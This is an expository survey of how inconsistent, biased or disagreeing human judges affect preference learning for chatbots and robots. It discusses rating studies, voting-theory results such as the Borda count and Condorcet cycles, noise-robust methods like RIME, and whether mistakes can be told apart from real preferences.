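*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies of human feedback that asked people the same question twice. People compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions, where only one reply in each pair used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

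Leaving ties aside, a judge who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat herself at about this rate, since

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

She would therefore disagree with an exact copy of herself on almost a third of the queries. Because this estimate comes from only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

People can be much more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), participants rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs again after a long delay with the two responses in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the same person's original rating, but different people agreed with one another far less.

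In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in two published sets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In the first set, one person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, one person gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, though the requests differed mainly in wording. These are extreme cases, but when one person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in the first set and 36% in the second.

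Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers are not preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and it is hard to see what opinion anyone could have about a routine greeting. The Bradley–Terry model treats such an answer as a noisy reading of a real utility. If the answers are random, the model will correctly learn that the two options are about equal, though some queries will be wasted. The greater danger is that people with no opinion will all favour the same option because of something irrelevant, such as the wording.

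### When standards change

People may become harder to please after using better chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed language models and choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. They kept only the 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model had changed since its release.

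For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. A change in the mix of voters can't explain all of this, because the share also rose by 1.9 points a month among votes from the same internet address. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend in 2024.

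A simple model accounts for both results. Suppose two replies have quality scores of 6 and 5, and a voter rejects any reply that scores below her threshold. If the threshold rises from 4 to 7, her vote changes from "the first is better" to "both are bad". If she had to choose, she would still choose the first reply, because her threshold doesn't affect which reply scores higher.

OpenAI researchers had checked for the same problem in an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They kept including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in the batches they sent to hired judges, and the share of judges who preferred one source to the other stayed roughly constant.

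People can give the same item different scores at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea appearing in both. That idea's average score rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. Individual scores moved so much that only a change of more than 4.4 points would be clear evidence that a particular scientist's opinion had changed. Between rounds, the researchers tuned a program to choose ideas the scientists would like. The new ideas scored higher, but the improvement disappeared after the researchers corrected for the change in the repeated idea's score.

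Comparisons can still be inconsistent if a judge changes her criteria. According to *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people who grade a language model's outputs revise their criteria as they see more of them. A judge who begins to care about brevity halfway through will reverse some of her earlier choices. The scientists in Zhang, Wang and Chen's study, however, gave each criterion about the same weight in both rounds.

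### How often do two judges agree?

Most published figures measure how often different people agree when they judge the same pair. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. The table includes the OpenAI summaries and three projects on chatbot replies: *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also from OpenAI; *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic; and *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models.

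| Study | Who agreed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired judges with each other | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired judges with researchers | 77% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Judges who supplied the training data | 73% |
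| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Judges hired separately | 77% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Hired judges with researchers | 63% |
| *RMB* | Students, on helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Students, on harmlessness | 86% |

Agreement rates from other formats need a different baseline. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), hired judges picked the best of four summaries and matched the researchers' choice only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When judges can call a tie, most disagreements are mild. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained experts with members of the public on 209 pairs. They gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

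Measured agreement also rises when researchers discard disputed cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for the raw answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar answers to each query, then dropped the queries on which even these were far apart and those with no clear overall winner. This filtering makes the data cleaner, but it also removes the cases that divide people from the reward model's training data.

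None of these rates shows why judges disagree. Take the 72% for the summaries. If everyone shared the same preference on each pair and got it right 83% of the time, two people would agree on

$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 72\%$$

of pairs. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes and 17% of people really preferred the other summary. Asking more people doesn't settle the matter. When the OpenAI researchers took the majority verdict of three hired judges, its agreement with their own verdicts rose from 72% to 77%, and both explanations predict about 78%.

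Asking the same person the same question again can separate random error from differences in taste. If a person's answers match only 68% of the time, as in the memory study, random error alone could produce most of the disagreement in the table. This comparison is loose because the tasks differ. But other evidence also suggests that many disagreements about summaries did not come from fixed taste. When the OpenAI researchers discussed pairs with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. One of them may have missed an error in a summary, though people in a discussion also give way to each other.

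### Order and fatigue

The order of the options can influence which one a judge prefers. Wang and colleagues' judges preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. The judges may have remembered the second response better, or stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in Indian languages, tested for an order effect by repeating 10% of comparisons with the options swapped. On average, people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time, so any effect of order was small.

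This bias is also easy to deal with by showing each pair in random order. A tendency to choose the second option then no longer favours any particular kind of behaviour, and it acts like random error.

Fatigue is harder to study because people who get tired are also getting practice and may be seeing different material. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people do when they stop paying attention.

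However, the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. The later batches stretched over weeks because of coursework and exams. This pattern is hard to interpret because three students who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting in the same room, and some of their near-perfect agreement could come from talking.

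Labelling tweets is also different from comparing behaviours. A tired judge who answers at random only slows the learner down, while one who falls back on an easy rule, such as choosing the longer reply, adds a systematic bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking preference data for this kind of bias.

### Choices that run in a circle

A judge may answer every query carefully and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$.

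The psychologist Amos Tversky showed how this might come about in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). The experiment used five bets, which people saw as wheels with a shaded winning sector:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

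Suppose each of five bets has a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. The difference in chances between neighbouring bets is hard to see, so a person may go by the prize and prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. The difference in chances between bets 1 and 5 is obvious, so she may prefer 5 to 1. The same could happen when people compare robot runs. If each of five runs is slightly faster and slightly rougher than the one before, a judge might ignore the roughness until she compares the first run with the last.

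Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary test and had them compare each pair 20 times. Most produced cycles. They chose 1 over 2 more than half the time, and so on down the list, but also chose 5 over 1 more than half the time.

Later researchers were sceptical. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical Issues in Measurement*, found a flaw in the significance test and concluded that only one of the eight students had clearly produced a cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that a person's choices can form a cycle even if she always has a consistent ranking, because the ranking may change from one occasion to the next. Suppose she ranks the options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two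 times in three. Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and found that consistent but changing rankings could explain many of the results.

True cycles in one person's preferences may therefore be rare. But an algorithm learns from the person's choices, which can form a cycle even if the underlying preferences don't.

### A cycle among consistent judges

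The same arithmetic applies to three people whose rankings never change. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785, in connection with voting. Suppose three judges rank three robot runs, one fast, one smooth and one quiet:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fast | Smooth | Quiet |
| Second | Smooth | Quiet | Fast |
| Third | Quiet | Fast | Smooth |

Two of the three judges prefer the fast run to the smooth one, two prefer the smooth run to the quiet one, and two prefer the quiet run to the fast one. No judge has made a mistake, and each would be easy to model alone, but no single utility function can reproduce their combined answers. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers best when all three runs have the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of each majority preference when the true figure is 67%.

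### What a single reward model does with disagreement

Most projects put everyone's answers into one pool and train one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this model learns when the answers depend on something it can't see, such as who gave them. They proved that it ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that goes back to the eighteenth century. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the others:

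$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited answers, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores, conditions that real training only approximates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Should it mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families? Most users are well off and would slightly prefer other advice, while for the rest the grant may decide whether they can afford college at all. With made-up utilities, the situation might look like this:

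| Advice | Well-off students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the grant | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| About something else | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |

The advice about the grant has the higher average utility. But if each student chooses the advice she prefers, the other advice wins 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant. If the grant were worth 1,000 to the low-income students instead of 10, their answers and the reward model would be the same.

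With only two options, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, it can overrule it. Suppose 60% of judges rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both rivals, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the data, A would have come first. The winner therefore depends partly on which poor replies the researchers included. Judges who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

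Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average of people's utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because the answers don't contain the necessary information. Scores could supply it if a 10 from one person means the same as a 10 from another. It is also debatable whether the average is the right goal, since it gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

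In practice, reward models can be even less sensitive to disagreement than the theory suggests. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every answer should predict a probability near 50% for a pair that splits people evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot replies. The models predicted about as strong a preference on pairs that divided the judges as on pairs where the judges agreed, even when trained on every individual answer instead of the majority verdict.

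### Policies that no outsider beats

If a cycle makes it impossible to rank the options, an algorithm can look for a group of good ones instead. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) took this approach to reinforcement learning policies. One policy beats another if its trajectories win more often than they lose against the other's. The algorithm tries to find the *Smith set*, the smallest group of policies in which every member beats every policy outside the group. If one policy beats all the others, it is the only member. In the example with the robot runs, all three runs belong to the set, but a fourth that everybody disliked would not.

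To find the set, the algorithm generates several trajectories from each policy and counts how many rivals each policy beats. It continues sampling until it can identify with high confidence which policies to keep, then creates new candidates from them. Members of the Smith set always beat more rivals than outsiders do, so they rank highest even when they beat one another in a circle.

The method doesn't need to assign utilities, but it needs many comparisons. To compare two policies, it matches every sampled trajectory of one with every sampled trajectory of the other. With 100 trajectories per policy, the upper limit the researchers set, a single pair of policies requires 10,000 comparisons. A programmed rule can make that many, as in the cancer simulations, but a person can't. The method also doesn't settle the final choice when preferences form a cycle, because the comparisons don't favour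 one member of the cycle over another.

### Playing against every rival

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) does settle on one policy. Munos and colleagues train a model that looks at two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

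$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, the game theory term for a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No rival can beat such a policy more than half the time on average. For the robot runs, the equilibrium policy chooses fast, smooth or quiet with equal probability. Against a rival that is always fast, it ties when it chooses fast, wins two-thirds of the time when it chooses quiet, and wins one-third of the time when it chooses smooth. If a tie counts as half a win, its average win rate is 50%.

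The guarantee is possible because the policy may choose at random. Busa-Fekete and colleagues had already proved that, under mild conditions, there is always a lottery over policies that no other policy beats. Nash learning also avoids the Borda count's dependence on poor alternatives. With the replies A, B and C, it would always choose A, whether or not C was in the data.

This method makes training more complicated, because the policy has to keep producing responses and comparing them with an opponent's. In Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original one. The resulting policy may also be unpredictable for users, who could get a different style of answer each time they ask. The method also does nothing for minorities. If 80% of students prefer other advice, no policy can beat one that never mentions the Pell Grant.

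### Keeping groups of judges apart

Protecting the low-income students requires a model that keeps their answers separate from everyone else's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups judges by patterns in their answers and learns a separate reward model for each group. It then trains the policy to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In the Pell Grant example, that group gets 4 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 2 if it doesn't, so the chatbot mentions it.

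This calculation weighs one group's utilities against another's, but preference comparisons don't determine the level or scale of a group's scores, so the researchers have to choose a common scale by convention. Each group's model also has fewer answers to learn from, and a small group with unusual demands can determine the result for everyone. The chatbot could instead follow the reward model for the user's own group, but it would then have to collect information about the user and guess the group correctly.

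Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy does not require grouping the judges. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score, and the range is wide where judges seem to be using different standards. They tested it on data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, with no label showing which standard applied. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one in 25% of cases where a user had tried to trick the chatbot. One version of the new model made this mistake in 13% of cases when it scored each reply by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

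That caution makes sense for harmful requests, where one group's objection is a good reason to refuse. If applied to every request, it would lead a chatbot to avoid anything people disagree about, including advice on the Pell Grant.

### Does disagreement count as error?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined samples of the chatbot replies that had divided judges, and sorted the reasons. A single case could have several.

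| Reason for disagreement | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements don't come from mistakes by the judges, since someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a thorough one can both be right about what suits them. But the researchers inferred the reasons from the replies, and a difference in length doesn't prove that the judges disagreed because of length. Some judges might also have changed their minds if asked again.

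Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing one winning reply hides agreement. They asked 20 Malaysians which of three replies to a question were acceptable, with three people judging each question. For 79% of the questions, at least two replies were acceptable to a majority. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined other territories to form Malaysia.

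The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the replies, and accepting replies at random at the same overall rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of the questions. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two can't reveal, but not that the majorities who accepted each answer shared a point of view.

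Treating all disagreement as legitimate would mean keeping the answers of people who weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, for 18.6% of requests, removing the least consistent judges reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. The consistent judges had rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, but they weren't necessarily better judges. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever she thinks about the differences between requests.

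Some disagreement comes from the question judges are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), judges agreed on 62% of pairs when asked which reply was better overall, but on 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety when they judged the two separately. Judges who answer separate questions don't have to weigh helpfulness against safety, but somebody still has to set that weighting before training a policy.

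## Can algorithms cope with judges who make mistakes?

Suppose every query has a right answer and judges sometimes miss it. Whether collecting more answers solves the problem depends on why they miss it.

### When more judges make things worse

If each judge errs at random 10% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 \approx 97\%$$

Now suppose the rougher of two robot runs is the better one, and each judge has a 60% chance of choosing the other because it looks smoother. A majority of three is then wrong with probability

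$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 65\%$$

and a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

These biased judges could still look reliable overall. If the smoother run is worse in only one of every six pairs, and the judges get all the other pairs right, they err on 10% of all pairs. The random judges have the same error rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to tell which remedy will work.

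Collecting more answers overcomes random error, but the number needed rises steeply with the error rate. If judges err 30% of the time, it takes about 20 of them for the majority to be right 97% of the time. If they err 40% of the time, it takes almost 90. A reward model averages over similar pairs in much the same way. To deal with a bias that the judges share, the designers have to change the clips or the question, or know the bias well enough to correct for it.

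### B-Pref's imperfect judges

Most researchers test their algorithms with a program that always prefers the clip with more reward. To find out how much damage mistakes do, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced this perfect judge with programs that each depart from it in one way:

- The *random* judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it often errs on close pairs and rarely on clear ones.
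- The *mistaken* judge reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the right answer is.
- The *short-sighted* judge gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The *skipping* judge declines to answer if both clips are poor.
- The *indifferent* judge calls a tie if the two clips have nearly the same reward.

The thresholds for skipping and for ties rise as the agent improves. Both are 10% of the total reward the current policy earns, on average, over the length of a clip. If that average is 20 points, the indifferent judge calls a tie whenever the two clips differ by less than 2 points.

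Metcalf and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with the same set of judges. In their results below, 1 means the agent did as well over the course of training as one that had the true reward.

| Task | Answers | Perfect | Indifferent | Skipping | Short-sighted | Random | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Four-legged walking | 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
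| Pressing a button | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweeping a ball into a hole | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

These are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of typically about 0.2, so small differences mean little. The mistaken judge did the most harm on every task. It reduced performance by a tenth on two-legged walking and by half on sweeping.

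Ties and skipped queries seem to have helped on four-legged walking, and Lee and colleagues found the same in their own runs. A perfect judge has to name a winner even when the clips are practically equal, and the reward model is then trained on that answer like any other win. When the judge can answer with a tie instead, the reward model learns that the clips are close.

Only the short-sighted judge has a systematic bias, and it did little damage, probably because the end of a walking clip looks much like the rest. A judge who preferred runs that looked good but weren't would be a harder test.

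### Limiting the pull of one answer

The simplest allowance for random error is a fixed error rate, such as the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed. It changes the predicted probability from $P$ to

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

Allowing for errors matters most when an answer contradicts a large gap in utility. Suppose the model scores one clip 5 points higher and the judge picks the other. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the gradient from this answer is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. With the allowance for errors, it is only 0.11. For a gap of 1 point, the allowance reduces the gradient only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.61. Answers that look like blunders therefore have little effect on training, but the model still learns from answers on close pairs.

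Lee and colleagues tried a similar technique called *label smoothing*, which treats every answer as 95% for the chosen clip and 5% for the other. It helped only marginally with the mistaken judge, probably because smoothing stops the gap between two clips from growing much beyond 3 points, but the wrong answer in the example above would still produce a gradient of 0.94.

### How RIME filters answers

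Another approach is to look for the wrong answers and remove them. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter to PEBBLE that measures how surprising each answer is. If the reward model gave the judge's answer a probability of $p$, the surprise is $-\ln p$. The method works as follows:

1. During PEBBLE's initial exploration, the reward model learns to predict the reward for reaching new states. This gives the filter a better starting point than arbitrary scores.
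2. Whenever new answers arrive, the program calculates the surprise of every answer collected so far.
3. It keeps the answers whose surprise is below a moving limit.
4. It reverses the answers whose surprise is above 6.9, which means that the model gave them less than one chance in 1,000.
5. It sets aside the answers in between and trains the reward model on the rest. An answer that it sets aside in one round can return in a later one.

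The derivation of the moving limit assumes that the surprise of a correct answer is never more than $\rho$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, and the wrong answer to the same query at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.3$, correct answers get at least 74% and wrong ones at most 26%. Wrong answers therefore have a surprise of at least 1.35, so a limit just below that would separate them perfectly from correct ones.

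In practice nobody knows which answers are correct, so RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest surprise among the answers it trusted in the previous round. The limit is

$$-\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the surprises. The factor $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is lenient while the model still knows little.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with a program that reversed a fixed share of its answers. The walking tasks show average returns, and the other two show success rates:

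| Task | Answers | PEBBLE, 10% errors | RIME, 10% errors | PEBBLE, 20% errors | RIME, 20% errors | PEBBLE, 30% errors | RIME, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 749 | 909 | 490 | 806 | 230 | 493 |
| Four-legged walking | 2,000 | 292 | 484 | 171 | 400 | 125 | 117 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 93% | 100% | 22% | 92% | 18% | 39% |
| Hammering | 20,000 | 37% | 47% | 20% | 41% | 16% | 2% |

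RIME was ahead on every task at error rates of 10% and 20%, though its success rate at hammering varied greatly between the five runs. At 30%, it was ahead on only two of the four tasks. Doubling the number of answers at that error rate raised its return on two-legged walking from 493 to 741 and its success rate on the button task from 39% to 80%. With the same number of answers, PEBBLE reached only 431 and 22%.

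Collecting more answers helped much less at higher error rates. When 40% of the answers about two-legged walking were wrong, collecting ten times as many raised RIME's return only from 498 to 555. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a majority vote needed almost 90 judges at that error rate.

The filter and the early training of the reward model worked best together. On two-legged walking, with 1,000 answers and 30% errors, early training alone gave a return of 483, the filter alone gave 457, and the full method gave 741.

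### Correct answers that look like mistakes

RIME checks each answer against the same reward model that the answers are supposed to correct. For example, a household robot's judge might nearly always prefer the faster of two runs, but choose the slower one in a pair where the faster robot brushes past a child. If the reward model has already learned to favor speed, it might give her answer a probability of 1 in 2,000. RIME would then reverse the answer and train the robot to prefer the run that endangered the child.

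The filter can also become very strict. In the tests with 30% errors, the limit settled at 0.97 for two-legged walking and 0.71 for the button task, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. By the end of training on the button task, therefore, RIME was keeping only answers that the model already agreed with or was almost neutral about.

Such a filter can strengthen a bias that judges share. In the earlier example, judges wrongly prefer the smoother run 60% of the time. If the reward model has learned to predict exactly that rate, the biased answers have a surprise of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ and the correct ones have a surprise of $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. A limit of 0.71 would keep every biased answer and remove every correct one, so all the remaining answers would favor the wrong run. A limit of 0.97 would keep every answer, which is better but leaves the bias unchanged.

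Recent tests show that a filter can fail when mistakes follow a pattern. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated judges whose errors depend on what the clips contain. Some judges tended to get a pair wrong when the two clips were similar, others when the forces in the robot's joints differed greatly, and others when the reward model scored the two clips about equally. RIME's performance fell significantly in some of these settings, and a method with no filter could do better in most of the settings tested.

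Patterned errors weren't always harder to filter out. On two-legged walking, RIME coped better with errors linked to joint forces than with random ones. Li and colleagues also tried language models as judges and found that their errors resembled the patterned ones. Most of the simulated judges failed on particular kinds of pair without favouring one kind of behaviour, so even these experiments only partly test systematic bias.

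### Do results with programs carry over to people?

In all these experiments, the judge was a program that derived its answers from a known reward and then altered some of them. Akrour pointed out in 2024 that most benchmarks rely on simulated users and that little is known about how closely these resemble real users. He found the practice understandable because it makes experiments reproducible. It also lets researchers measure success exactly, which they cannot do if the goal exists only in someone's head.

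Researchers have continued to simulate human judges. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) follows B-Pref in altering a program's answers to make it resemble a person, changing 16% of them in one condition and 28% in another. Even studies of differences between judges often use simulated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) trains agents on answers from 100 simulated judges who weigh immediate and later rewards differently, but all start from the same true reward, so they can differ in their mistakes but not in their underlying goals.

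When researchers do use human judges, they often serve as the judges themselves. In *LEMUR* (2026), two of the researchers trained a simulated runner, one preferring speed and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 queries in under half an hour, and agents trained on each person's answers moved in clearly different ways. *LEMUR* notes that its judges knew the task and the method, so the experiment shows that human feedback can work but not how non-experts would behave.

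A few studies have tested the same algorithm with both human judges and a program as the judge. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that people made mistakes on 5% to 10% of queries, and that agents trained on their answers generally performed worse than agents trained on a program's. To see whether the mistakes caused this gap, the researchers added errors to the program's answers. Error rates similar to those of the human judges made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, so random mistakes explain only part of the gap.

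Switching to a simulated judge can also change how algorithms compare. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) combined Preference Transformer, the reward model that learns which moments matter, with two algorithms for learning the policy. One did about as well with a program's answers as with people's. The other did much worse with the program's answers, so testing only with the program would have underestimated it.

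*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human answers for one of its hopping datasets because a program's answers were ineffective there, even in large numbers. Kim and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote B-Pref, had already warned that tests with such programs can be misleading.

People may even prefer the clip with less reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward displayed above each one to help them with close pairs. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower total. The researchers attribute this to movements that score well but look clumsy or indirect. The display should have made people more likely to choose the higher total, so their choice is stronger evidence of a real preference.

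### Forty per cent wrong, and a backflip anyway

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. Five students with no knowledge of robotics each gave 100 answers to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. The researchers told them only the goal. The students judged clips from RIME and PEBBLE in mixed order, without knowing which was which. RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE, and the robot trained with it learned to do several backflips in a row.

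Almost 40% of the students' answers were wrong when judged by a reward that experts had written for backflips. This is surprising, because RIME had failed on simulated running when 40% of answers were random errors, even with 10,000 answers. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of the students' "errors" were not random. The students may have been choosing between clips that were almost equally good, where a wrong answer does little harm, or they may have had a reasonable idea of a good backflip that differed from the experts' formula.

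If the second explanation is right, it is wrong to call these answers errors. Measuring human judges' error rates always requires a standard for the right answer, and preference-based learning is meant for tasks where nobody has a reliable one.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

It might seem that enough answers would eventually show which of a judge's choices are mistakes, but they can't. Add a number $\beta$ for the judge's reliability to the Bradley–Terry model:

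$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta\,[U(\tau_1) - U(\tau_2)]\big)$$

When $\beta$ is large, the judge nearly always picks what she values more. When it is zero she guesses, and when it is negative she tends to pick what she values less. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability unchanged. A judge who wants smooth driving and usually chooses it is therefore just as likely to give any answer as one who wants rough driving but usually chooses smooth driving by mistake.

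Nobody would take the second description seriously, but less extreme cases are a real problem. Suppose a judge's answers fit the score

$$2 \times \text{success} + 1 \times \text{smoothness}$$

The judge may value both success and smooth movement, or she may care only about success and be misled by smooth movement. Her answers are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them won't show which is true. But the robot should give up a little success for a smoother run only if she values both.

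Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. Their proof covers actions in general, including choosing between two clips.

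Even an observer who could predict the person's every action could not work out $R$, because every possible reward function can be paired with some planner to produce her behaviour. She might want nothing and act out of fixed habit, want exactly what she does at each moment, or want the opposite and get everything wrong. An agent that maximises one of these reward functions may perform very badly under her real one.

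Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help here to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding just two minus signs to a sensible description of a person turns it into one in which she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The description of her as a creature of habit is about as short as possible, since it contains little more than the behaviour itself.

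A sensible description of a judge is probably longer, because it has to include the details of her biases. For example, experiments have found that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people offer for a product, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible description is longer is a conjecture, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the argument is enough to show that simplicity can't be relied on to pick out the right description.

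The observer needs an assumption about which choices count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

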